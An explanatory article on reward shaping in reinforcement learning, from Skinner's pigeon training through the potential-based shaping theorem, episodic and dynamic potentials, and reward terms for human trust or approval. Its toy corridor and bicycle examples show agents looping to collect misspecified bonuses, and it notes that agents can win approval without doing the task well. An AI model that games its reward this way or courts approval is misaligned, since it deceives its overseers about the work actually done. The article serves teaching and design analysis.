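# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning: from faster learning to rewards for human trust and approval

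## What reward shaping is and where it came from

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. Most problems come with an obvious reward, such as a win in a game or the profit on a trade. Shaping adds rewards for progress along the way. The reference-work entry *Reward Shaping* describes it as a technique, inspired by animal training, for making a problem easier to learn. More recently, some researchers have instead used it to make machines pursue something the obvious reward leaves out, such as a person's trust.

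### Learning from reward

A small robot moves along a corridor of six squares, numbered 1 to 6, with a charging dock in square 6. It starts in square 1 and can move one square left or right at each step (moving left from square 1 leaves it where it is). It receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the dock, which ends the run, and 0 for every other move. The robot is the *agent*, the squares are the *states* and the moves are the *actions*. The reward it receives for progress on its job is the *task reward*, written R. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The best policy in this corridor is "always move right".

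Comparing policies requires a score for a whole run, and reinforcement learning uses the *return* for this:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first move, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always moves right gets a return of 1 from square 5, 0.9 from square 4, 0.81 from square 3 and about 0.66 from square 1. These numbers make up the policy's *value function*, which gives, for each state, the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. The return is an expected value because in most tasks chance affects both where an action leads and what reward it brings. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

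The robot begins with none of this knowledge. As Laud (2004) explains in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent doesn't know what its actions do or what the results are worth until it has tried them. So the robot starts by moving at random, and because the only reward is at the far end, it gets no guidance until it happens to reach the dock. That takes 30 moves on average in the six-square corridor and 10,100 in a corridor of 101 squares. Realistic tasks are harder still, because designers usually describe a state by a list of features, such as position, speed and battery level, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of features.

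Even after reaching the dock once, the agent still has to work out which of its many earlier moves deserved the credit. Laud suggests that this *temporal credit assignment problem* may be the biggest challenge in reinforcement learning. A simple learning rule that updates each square's value using the value of the next square raises only the value of square 5 after the first success. The value of square 4 rises on a later run, and the increase spreads back to the start about one square at a time. Laud uses the term *reward horizon* for the delay between an action and an accurate estimate of its worth, and argues that the purpose of shaping is to shorten it.

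Suppose the designer knows that the dock is somewhere to the right. They can add a bonus of 0.1 for every move to the right, which gives the robot useful feedback from its first steps. This bonus is the *shaping term*, written F, and the robot trains on R + F. The job has not changed, so the designer should still judge the robot on R alone. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the field, builds its theory around this split between the reward for training and the reward for evaluation. The designer then needs to know whether a solution to the shaped problem also solves the original one, and whether the shaped problem is really easier.

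The difference between R and R + F matters even in the corridor. Heading straight for the dock is still the best policy for R + F with a bonus of 0.1, but not with a bonus of 0.3. With the larger bonus, a robot in square 5 would earn 1.3 by entering the dock and ending the run, but it can earn a return of about 1.42 by stepping left, then right, and repeating this for ever, which earns nothing under R.

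### From animal training to robots

The name "reward shaping" comes from behavioural psychology, where shaping means rewarding rough versions of a desired behaviour and then gradually becoming stricter. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* defines shaping as the "differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response" and credits the psychologist B. F. Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals" with the first use of the word. To teach a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall, Skinner first gave it food for turning slightly towards the spot. Once the bird did this often, he withheld food until it moved towards the spot, then until it brought its head forward, and finally until its beak made contact. Waiting to reward the first peck might not have worked, because an untrained bird may never peck the spot.

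Skinner dated an early success to 1943, when he, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman used shaping to teach a pigeon to swipe at a ball while they were working on a wartime project sponsored by General Mills. He wrote that the result amazed them, and that Breland gave up a promising career in psychology to train animals commercially (*Cumulative Record*, Chapter 11, reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022).

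The term "shaping" had reached robotics by 1994, when Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), in *Robot Shaping*, used reinforcement learning to train simulated and real robots towards a behaviour that the designer had fixed in advance. They got the best results when both the robot's control architecture and the training strategy matched the structure of the behaviour, and they found that what worked in simulation carried over smoothly to real robots. In *Crawling Towards the Light*, a review of their later book on the subject, Shalizi notes that they borrowed both "shaping" and the vocabulary of "reinforcement" from Skinner, and that they used trial, error and reward instead of explicit programming.

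The two also worked with Joseba Urzelai and Dario Floreano on robots that explored, recharged their batteries and handled objects. Their paper, *Incremental Robot Shaping*, calls robot training "remarkably similar" to the way psychologists train laboratory animals, since in both cases rewards and punishments gradually turn spontaneous behaviour into the behaviour the trainer wants. Instead of a human trainer, they used a *reinforcement program*, software that scored the robot's behaviour. They regarded this program as a high-level specification of the desired behaviour, which learning translated into a working controller. The robot's only reward was this score, with no separate task reward.

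The idea of adding a term to an existing reward took shape in the 1990s. According to *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, Matarić interpreted shaping in 1994 as designing a more complex reward function, and Dorigo and Colombetti used it to turn an expert's instructions into reward while a real robot carried out its task. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm tried to separate the extra rewards from the base task, and found that an agent rewarded for progress on a simulated bicycle learned to ride in a loop. A year later Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* which additions leave the best policy unchanged in any environment.

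Reward shaping in reinforcement learning kept Skinner's purpose, which was to avoid a long wait for the first success, but not his procedure. Skinner's trainer uses only food as a reward and keeps changing which behaviour earns it. A turn of the head that earns food early in the session earns nothing later, and by the end only the target behaviour is rewarded. A standard shaping term, by contrast, is a fixed rule. In the corridor, a move to the right earns an extra 0.1 on the first run and on the ten-thousandth. When Laud applies the example of an animal and a feeding lever to reinforcement learning, the rule is also fixed. It rewards any action that brings the animal closer to the lever and penalises any action that does nothing or takes it further away.

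The trainer stops rewarding a pigeon for half-turns, but an agent can collect a fixed bonus for as long as the run lasts, so the designer has to be sure in advance that leaving the bonus in place will do no harm. Some later methods revise F during training. They are the main subject of Bahrpeyma's review, which calls them *dynamic reward shaping*. These methods are closer to Skinner's practice, but they still leave R in place and add to it.

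### The same goal sooner, or a different goal

In most of this work, the designer accepts R as a description of the task and adds the extra reward to help the agent learn it with less experience. Shaping succeeds if the final policy is as good, measured by R, as the best policy for R alone, and the agent reaches it faster than it would have without the extra reward. According to Bahrpeyma, there are established theoretical results on the first condition for particular kinds of shaping term, but much less theory on the second.

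A designer may also add a term because R leaves out something that matters. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) considers agents that must avoid obstacles. The best policy under the original reward can leave almost no space between the agent and the obstacle, so the paper adds a cost that begins some distance out from the obstacle's surface. This cost changes the optimal policy by design, so that the agent keeps clear of the obstacle. The paper calls the added term "reward augmentation" to distinguish it from classical shaping.

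Few papers make this distinction so carefully. *ARMS* (2026), on teams of learning agents that seldom receive a reward, describes faster learning as the main goal of shaping and adds only that shaping "may change the learned policy". This is a warning about a side effect, but in the obstacle case the designer wants that change.

In *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) use reward shaping, a technique "initially developed to accelerate the learning speed of an agent", to raise a person's trust in a robot. Earlier research had found that a robot that maximises its task reward often loses its human partner's trust, while a robot that maximises trust does the task less well. They therefore designed a reward term that raises trust while keeping the loss of task reward below a chosen limit. They tested it on a simulated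 search-and-rescue mission with a mathematical model in place of the human partner, so the results don't measure the trust of actual people.

Guo and colleagues use Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. In the simulated mission, the robot enters a building first and advises its partner whether to put on heavy protective gear. The partner is uncertain whether there is a threat inside, and is vulnerable because they may be injured if the advice is wrong.

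This definition treats trust as an attitude that a person has towards the robot, which is different from what the person does and from how good the robot is. A partner may follow the robot's advice without trusting the robot, perhaps because there is no time to argue, or may trust a robot that is often wrong. A shaping term that rewards an attitude, such as trust, approval or comfort, is an *attitude term*.

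Faster learning is no evidence that an attitude term works, because the term is meant to change the goal. The designer has to measure the new goal directly, for example by the distance from the obstacle or the partner's trust. The designer also needs to know how much task return the term sacrifices. Guo and colleagues measure this as the *performance loss*, which is the task return of the best policy for R minus the task return of the best policy for R + F. For a teaching aid, the performance loss should be zero. For an attitude term, some loss may be acceptable, so a drop in task return doesn't by itself show that the term has failed, but someone has to decide how much loss to accept.

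Keeping R separate from F is useful even when the designer wants trust as well as a finished mission. In that case R + F is mathematically the correct reward, and an agent that receives only the sum cannot distinguish its parts. But a designer who merges them can no longer see how much adding F reduces performance on the mission. Keeping R separate also helps to locate faults. Urzelai and colleagues observed that a trained robot can disappoint because it has not learned what its trainers taught it, or because it has learned correctly from trainers who taught it the wrong thing. More training can help with the first problem but makes the second worse, and a term that changes the goal always risks the second.

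### Adding to a reward, replacing it, and paying for an attitude

Sources differ on whether "shaping" includes replacing the reward as well as adding to it. *ARMS* defines it as altering the original reward "either by replacing the original reward or augmenting it", so that the agent trains on either R + F or F alone. Bahrpeyma counts only addition as shaping and classifies neighbouring methods by what they do to the task reward. Some replace it. Others redistribute it, for example by spreading a single final score over the steps that led to it, or recompute it as though the agent had been pursuing a different target. A last group leaves the reward unchanged and alters something else, such as how the agent chooses actions. This classification is specific to the review and is not standard terminology, but the distinction between adding and replacing is useful. A designer who adds F to R can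 still judge the result by R, whereas replacing R removes the original task from the training process, so any judgement has to come from outside.

This distinction also helps with a confusion that arises whenever people are involved in training. A person can provide the reward signal, the entire reward can be built from a person's judgements, or the agent can be rewarded for a person's attitude towards it. These are different things, but all three tend to go by names such as "human feedback" or "approval".

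*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a system in which a person provides the signal. A trainer watches the agent and expresses approval or disapproval, for instance by pressing a button. The agent uses this feedback to learn a model that predicts how strongly the trainer would approve of each action in each state, then picks the action with the highest prediction. Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, it does not try to maximise a discounted sum of future rewards, because an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when giving feedback. In two test domains, lay users trained agents this way, and the agents reached a good policy sooner than ones that learned without a trainer.

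Knox and Stone removed the task reward so that only the trainer would determine what counts as good behaviour. They say that they use "shaping" as animal trainers do, and that reinforcement learning researchers more often restrict the word to methods that combine the shaping signal with the task reward. In Bahrpeyma's terms, TAMER replaces the reward. Human feedback can also be added to the task reward. Knox and Stone cite earlier work by Thomaz and Breazeal, whose agent learned in a virtual kitchen from the sum of a person's feedback and the reward from the environment.

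Developers of language models often learn the whole reward from human judgements because nobody can write down a reliable formula for a good answer. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a *reward model* that scores each response. They then train the language model on those scores. Bahrpeyma classes this method as replacement and concludes that, without a separately available reward R, one cannot ask whether training has preserved the best policy for R. That leaves the statistical question of whether the reward model still reflects what people want once the language model produces responses unlike those that people compared.

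An attitude term differs from both in what it rewards. In the simulation by Guo and colleagues, the added term rewards the robot for trust, even though no person supplies any signal during training. A trust term therefore doesn't require feedback from the person whose trust is at stake. In TAMER, a person supplies every signal, but the aim is to perform the task well rather than to win the trainer's approval, which serves as evidence of how well the agent is doing.

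Approval is the hard case because it can be both evidence and a goal. The designer may treat a button press as evidence that the agent did well, or may want the approval for its own sake. The difference is only in the designer's intentions, since the agent receives the same number either way. If the agent gets approval without doing the task well, training will reinforce that behaviour too.

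## Writing a shaping term that leaves the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, report behaviour similar to that of the robot that paces beside its dock to collect a bonus. They trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned the bonus on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

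A shorter version of the robot's corridor makes the sums easy to follow. It has three squares, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with the goal just beyond square 2, and the robot starts in square 0. The other rules are as before: a wall at the left end, a task reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9. The designer adds 0.5 for every step forward and nothing for a step back. Going straight to the goal then gives a return of

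0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × (0.5 + 1) ≈ 2.17

while stepping back and forth between squares 0 and 1 for ever gives

0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.81² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63

On the task reward alone, the first policy has a return of 0.81 and the second has a return of 0, but adding the bonus gives the second policy the higher return.

A smaller bonus would avoid this, as it did in the longer corridor, but the largest safe bonus depends on the task. Here it is about 0.27. If the goal reward were 0.5 instead of 1, it would fall to about 0.13, and a different discount factor would also change it. To calculate it, the designer must know the task in detail, and with that knowledge may not need a learning agent.

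### The 1999 theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of bonus that needs no such calculation. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they build the bonus from a *potential*, a function Φ that gives each state a number. The number is usually a guess at how promising the state is, but the theorem allows any number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

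on top of the task reward. This is *potential-based shaping*. The agent gains the (discounted) potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves, so stepping back from a promising state has a cost.

The theorem has two parts. First, a term of this form is *sufficient* for *policy invariance*, meaning that the best policies for R + F are exactly the best policies for R, whatever the task reward and however the environment responds to the agent's actions. Second, this form is *necessary*, because any other added term may make a worse policy look best unless the designer assumes more about the task. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus proved the first part in 1975, and Ng, Harada and Russell later proved it again and added a partial version of the second.

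*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains that the name "potential-based shaping" comes from physics. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a task with states, actions and rewards.) A hiker who climbs from a valley to a hut gains the same potential energy by every path, because the gain depends only on the heights of the two ends. Similarly, apart from the discounting, the total reward that potential-based shaping adds depends only on the first and last states.

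### Why the terms cancel

Take a run of three moves, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂ to s₃. With discounting, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it, the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on. After T moves, the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), whichever states the agent visited in between.

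If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. This leaves

shaped return = task return − Φ(s₀)

The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), and the ranking of the policies stays the same. This is also true when outcomes are random, because the equation holds for each possible run and therefore for the average over runs. The argument doesn't depend on where actions lead, so it applies to every environment.

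The same cancellation shows what happens to individual decisions. Let Q(s, a) be the expected task return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows some policy, and let Q′(s, a) be the same quantity for R + F. A run that begins in s loses Φ(s), so

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted amount depends on the state but not on the action, so if moving right is worth 0.2 more than moving left in some state under R, it is also worth 0.2 more under R + F.

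Ng, Harada and Russell reached this result for the best policy through the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action by the reward it brings and the value of the next state:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states and max picks the best next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

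This is the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, with Q − Φ in place of Q. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q − Φ must equal Q′.

Toryn Klassen notes in a summary of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the relation between Q′ and Q holds for every policy, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. This matters in practice because learning rarely produces a perfect policy. An agent that falls 0.05 short of the best possible return under R + F also falls 0.05 short under R.

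### Repairing the corridor

Suppose the designer sets the potential to 0.81 in square 0, 0.9 in square 1, 1 in square 2 and 0 at the goal. For the three squares, these are the task returns of a robot that walks straight to the goal. The rewards become:

| Move | Task reward R | Shaping term F | R + F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
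| 2 to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| 1 back to 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 | −0.171 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0, moving left | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081 | −0.081 |

Every correct move now scores 0 and every wrong move scores less than 0, so the robot can detect a mistake from a single step. The shaped return is 0 for going straight to the goal and −0.81 for stepping back and forth between squares 0 and 1. This gap of 0.81 is the same as under the task reward alone.

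A designer who could write down this ideal potential would already have solved the task. But even a poor potential cannot change which policy is best, although it can slow learning. Suppose the designer badly misjudges the potential and sets it to 5 in square 0 and 0 everywhere else. The robot now loses 5 when it leaves square 0 and gains 4.5 when it comes back. Going to the goal returns −4.19, which is still better than the −5 from pacing between squares 0 and 1 or standing still in square 0.

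### A cycle can earn shaping reward

A common explanation of the theorem, that an agent earns no shaping reward by going round in a cycle, is exactly true only when γ = 1. Bahrpeyma corrects it for the discounted case, where single steps in a cycle can bring a positive shaping reward, but looping still gives a policy no advantage.

With some potentials, a lap can earn a positive total shaping reward. A natural potential for the corridor is minus the distance to the goal, which gives −3, −2 and −1 for the three squares and 0 for the goal. A step from square 0 to square 1 then earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, and the step back earns 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7. With the second step discounted, the lap earns 1.2 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = 0.57. In general, a lap of n steps that starts and ends at state s earns (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive whenever Φ(s) is negative.

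A robot that paces forever collects 3 in shaping reward this way, and so does a robot that stands still in square 0, at 0.3 per step. A robot that walks to the goal also collects 3 (1.2, then 0.99, then 0.81 after discounting), plus the task reward, for a total of 3.81. Positive shaping rewards along a loop in the training logs therefore don't necessarily indicate a fault. To find out, a designer can check whether other policies from the same starting state would collect the same total shaping reward.

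### What "necessary" means

The original bonus of 0.5 per forward step fails this check. A robot in square 0 can push against the wall twice, or step forward and back. Both routes take two moves and end in square 0, but the first earns a bonus of 0 and the second earns 0.5. Under a potential-based term, both would earn (0.81 − 1)Φ(0).

Jenner and colleagues prove that a bounded F must be potential-based if all endless runs from the same state collect the same discounted total of F. So if a bounded F is not potential-based, there is at least one state from which two endless runs collect different totals. Suppose the totals differ by 0.5. Someone could then design a task in which the agent can choose between the two runs, and the run with the smaller total of F has a task return 0.25 higher. That run is better under R, but the other is better under R + F. The necessity half uses this idea to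 show that any term that is not potential-based changes the best policy in some task.

The term may still be harmless in the designer's own task. If a ratchet stopped the robot in the corridor from moving backwards, the bonus of 0.5 would do no harm, because the robot couldn't repeat a forward step. A bonus of 0.2 would also do no harm if the robot could move freely and the goal reward were 1. The necessity half applies when the designer wants a guarantee without assuming anything about the transitions or the task reward.

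Designers usually know something about which transitions are possible. In a grid of rooms, for example, they may not know where the walls are, but they know the agent can't jump from one corner to the other. The 1999 proof allowed for every possible transition, so it left open whether this kind of partial knowledge makes other terms safe. Jenner and colleagues show that it often doesn't. They assume the designer has a list of the transitions that might be possible. Potential-based terms are still the only ones that leave the best policy unchanged for every task reward and every environment consistent with the list, provided that whenever two different states can follow the current one, the list includes a different action leading to each.

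A designer who knows the exact task can use more than potential-based shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. Those beyond potential-based shaping may fail to do so if the environment changes.

Bahrpeyma describes another method, by Forbes and colleagues, for tasks that end. The designer can start from any bonus but must deduct all of it before the end of the run. The deduction has to make up for discounting, so with γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.5 requires a deduction of about 0.62 two steps later. The designer also cannot deduct a bonus before the agent has received it. The bonuses cancel as in the 1999 proof, except that the deduction can come later than the next step.

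### Runs that end

The proof above relied on a run that never ends. Most training runs do end, and then the last potential doesn't fade away. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out the sum for a run of N steps:

shaped return = task return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), but its actions affect where and when the run ends, so the leftover γᴺΦ(s_N) can change the best policy. Grześ gives an example with two goals. The agent gets a task reward of 0 for entering the first and 100 for entering the second, but the designer has mistakenly given the first a potential of 1,000 and the second 10. From a neighbouring state with a potential of 0, the agent gets 1,000γ for entering the first goal and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. It therefore chooses the wrong goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and designers almost always use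 a larger γ.

The goal's potential can change the best policy even when there is only one goal. If the goal in the corridor has a potential of −2 and every square has a potential of 0, the robot gets 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 for reaching the goal and 0 for staying away. Its best policy is then to stay away.

This problem does not arise in the infinite-run proof, where an agent can stay in the goal forever and receive γΦ(goal) − Φ(goal) at every step. Those rewards would exactly cancel the leftover. But training software stops the run at the goal, so the agent never receives them.

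The fix is to set the potential to zero in the state where the run stops. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but the 2017 paper shows that this only moves the problem back one state, since the leftover becomes γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1}). The agent must receive the shaping reward on the last step, which is −Φ(s_{N−1}) when the final potential is zero. In the repaired corridor, this is the −1 that the robot receives on entering the goal. It cancels the potential left over from the previous state and is not a penalty for success.

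The rule applies however a run ends. If the software cuts each run off after 1,000 steps, the state the agent has reached by then counts as the final state of that run, and its potential must be zero there. The same state keeps its usual potential in runs that only pass through it. For undiscounted tasks in which every run ends at a goal, Grześ shows that any constant can replace zero, as long as it is the same for all goals.

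Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, apply the rule in a current system. They ask a vision language model, which takes both images and text, which of two pictures shows a robot closer to its goal, and train a potential function on the answers. They set the potential to zero in terminal states. The reward for reaching the goal is 1, and they keep the potential below 0.9 in all other states so that the shaped reward for the final step stays positive. The theorem does not require this limit, but they chose it to make the goal attractive to a learner that is still exploring.

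The leftover also matters to a designer who wants to change the goal. Suppose a robot keeps an estimate of its partner's trust as part of its state, and the designer uses this estimate as the potential. The robot then gains reward when trust rises and loses it when trust falls. If the potential is zero at the end of each run, the best policy is still the same as it would be without the term, and the robot will not give up any task reward for trust. The designer can make a run that ends in high trust worth more only by keeping the leftover, as Guo and colleagues deliberately do.

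### The discount factor must match

The γ in the shaping term has to be the same γ that the agent uses to compute its return. A tempting shortcut is to leave it out and pay the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and Grześ gives this as an example of a term that loses the general guarantee. The reason is clear from splitting the plain difference in two:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The first part leaves the best policy unchanged. The second is a bonus for every step into a state with high potential, and the agent can keep collecting it for as long as it stays in such states.

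If the potential from the repaired corridor is made ten times too large, its values are 8.1, 9 and 10, with 0 at the goal. With γ in the term, a robot in square 2 gets −9 for entering the goal and −10 for pacing between squares 2 and 1 forever, so it enters the goal. With the plain difference, entering the goal still gives −9, but pacing gives about −0.53 in total, so the robot never finishes. An engineer can make the same mistake by changing the agent's discount factor during tuning and forgetting that the shaping code has its own copy.

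If γ = 1, the two versions are identical. However, the last potential no longer shrinks as the run gets longer, so the cancellation argument works only if the run ends. For this case, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state, and the potential there must be zero.

### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to improve the potential as the agent learns, and Müller and Kudenko's system does so throughout training. The original theorem assumed a fixed potential. Some researchers, including Laud, believed the agent could not settle on a policy until the shaping reward had settled.

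Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove otherwise. They add the time to the potential:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The agent gains a certain number on arriving in a state, and it must give up that same number on leaving, even if the designer has revised the potential in between. The terms then cancel as before, and every policy from a given start loses the same amount, Φ(s₀, t₀). If the designer instead subtracts the revised potential, the difference between the old and new values stays in the return.

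A maze experiment tested whether agents still learn the best route when the potential keeps changing. The shortest route took 41 steps, and agents received a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. Every time an agent entered a square, the program drew a new potential for it at random. The range was 0 to 50 for one group of agents and 0 to the distance to the goal for another, which on average rewarded moving away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 runs each, both groups still learned the 41-step route, although they took longer than agents without shaping. The result supports the proof that a changing potential leaves the best policy unchanged, even under harsh conditions, but the maze was small and the agent could keep a separate value for every square and action.

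Modern agents store past moves and learn from them repeatedly, so a stored move carries a shaping reward computed from an old potential. Müller and Kudenko recompute the stored rewards whenever the potential changes, and cite the 2012 proof as their guarantee. Bahrpeyma questions whether the proof covers this recomputation. If the software updates Φ(s′) but keeps the old Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee no longer holds. If it updates both, each stored reward is a correct potential-based reward for the current potential, and the agent faces a series of shaped problems that all have the same best policies. However, the 2012 proof describes one continuous process rather than a series of problems, and it doesn't show that a learner will cope with the changes.

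When several agents learn together, the guarantee is weaker and covers only the set of *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko used a game in which two agents get 10 if they choose the same action, −10 if they choose differently, and 5 if the first agent takes a safe option instead. Without shaping, the pair learned to earn the 10 less than ten per cent of the time. With random potentials they did so more often, and they never settled on the mismatched choices. The shaping left the set of equilibria unchanged but affected which one the agents reached. Grześ adds that the leftover is a danger here too, because if the game stops after two moves and the state for mismatched choices has a large enough potential, ending there becomes a new equilibrium.

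### A checklist for a proposed term

1. **Find the potential.** Write down one number for each state and check that the term equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every move. If no potential is obvious, compare two routes of equal length between the same two states. If their discounted bonuses differ, the term does not qualify.
2. **Compare the discount factors.** The γ in the term must be the one the agent learns with.
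3. **Check the size of the potential.** It must stay within fixed limits if runs can go on for ever.
4. **Look at every way a run can stop,** including failures and time limits. The potential must be zero in the final state, and the agent must still receive the shaping reward for the last step.
5. **If the potential changes,** subtract on leaving a state the same number that the agent gained on arriving. When recomputing stored rewards, update both potentials.
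6. **If the term fails,** don't assume that it is harmful, but look for an argument that covers this particular task and repeat it whenever the task reward or the environment changes.
7. **Ask what the term is for.** If the agent should accept a lower task return in exchange for something else, such as a person's trust, a term that passes every test above will not make it do so.

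## Choosing a potential and testing whether learning is faster

A shaping term can pass every check in the list above and still fail to speed up learning, because the theorem covers only which policy is best, not how long the agent takes to find it.

### A shorter lookahead

Laud and DeJong (2003) define the reward horizon precisely in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*. A task has a reward horizon of H if, in every state that the best policy visits, the agent can find the best next move by comparing all plans of H moves, with only a small chance of error. The returns must also vary little enough by chance that the agent can tell the plans apart without a huge number of trials.

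On the task reward alone, the three-square corridor has a horizon of 3, because a robot in square 0 gets no reward until its third move. With the ideal potential (0.81, 0.9 and 1), the horizon is 1, because every wrong move immediately scores less than the right one. If the designer underestimates square 1's potential as 0.6, a step right from square 0 scores −0.27 and a push against the wall scores −0.081, so a robot that looks one move ahead makes the wrong choice. Over two moves, going right twice scores 0 and the best alternative scores about −0.15, so the error raises the horizon to 2.

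Lengthening the horizon quickly increases the number of plans to consider. With four actions, each of which can lead to two states, there are 4 possible plans for one move, 32 for two and 16,384 for five. Laud and DeJong describe an algorithm whose learning time grows exponentially with the horizon but doesn't depend on the total number of states, only on the number that a good policy is likely to visit. They designed this algorithm for the proof, because ordinary ones are hard to analyse. In a brief experiment with ordinary Q-learning, they found that a shorter horizon also helped. Laud found the same in a grid world and a two-legged walking task.

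The differences between states matter more than the values themselves. If the designer overestimates all three squares by 0.5, every step between squares scores 0.05 less, so those steps keep their order. But the goal's potential has to stay at zero, so entering the goal now scores −0.5, which is lower than the −0.24 for stepping back from square 2.

Littman (2022) recommends rewards that give a short horizon and a large *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the others. Potential-based shaping can shorten the horizon, so the agent may see the gap after one move instead of three, but it doesn't change the size of the gap.

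Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, calculate how much a rough guess at the value function can reduce exploration. They start from UCBVI, an algorithm that builds a model of the environment and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The designer supplies a guess at each state's value and a factor β, chosen so that β times the guess is never below the true value. The modified algorithm scales the exploration bonus by the guess and caps each value estimate at β times the guess.

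Suppose an agent starts at a junction where the best possible return is 0.8, and the guess for the left branch is 0.4. With β = 1.5, the left branch can be worth at most 0.6, so the agent soon abandons it, along with every state reachable only through it. With β = 2.5, the branch could be worth up to 1, so the agent has to explore it. Gupta and colleagues prove that the main part of the return lost during learning depends on the number of states that the guess doesn't rule out, which may be far smaller than the total.

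Their simulations fit this account. Shaping sped up learning a lot in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and can rule out one side, but less in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. Setting β to 1.2 or 1.5 made little difference, but very large values slowed learning. The proof doesn't cover potential-based shaping, because it uses the guess in the bonus and the cut-off, not as a shaping term F. It does suggest that shaping helps most when the agent can rule out a large part of the environment.

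### Shaping as a choice of starting values

*Q-learning* is a standard method that keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After every move, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such agents. One trains on R + F, while the other trains on R alone but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Wiewiora proves that if both have the same experiences, they make the same updates.

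To see why, suppose the corridor has the ideal potential and the robot's first move is from square 1 back to square 0. An agent that starts from zeros and trains on R + F receives −0.171, which is also the value of its bracket. An agent that starts from the potential receives 0, and its bracket is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The second agent's estimates stay exactly Φ(s) above the first agent's, so the differences between actions are the same for both. The two agents therefore behave in the same way if they choose actions by those differences. Most agents do, including *ε-greedy* ones, which take the action with the highest estimate except for a small share ε of random moves.

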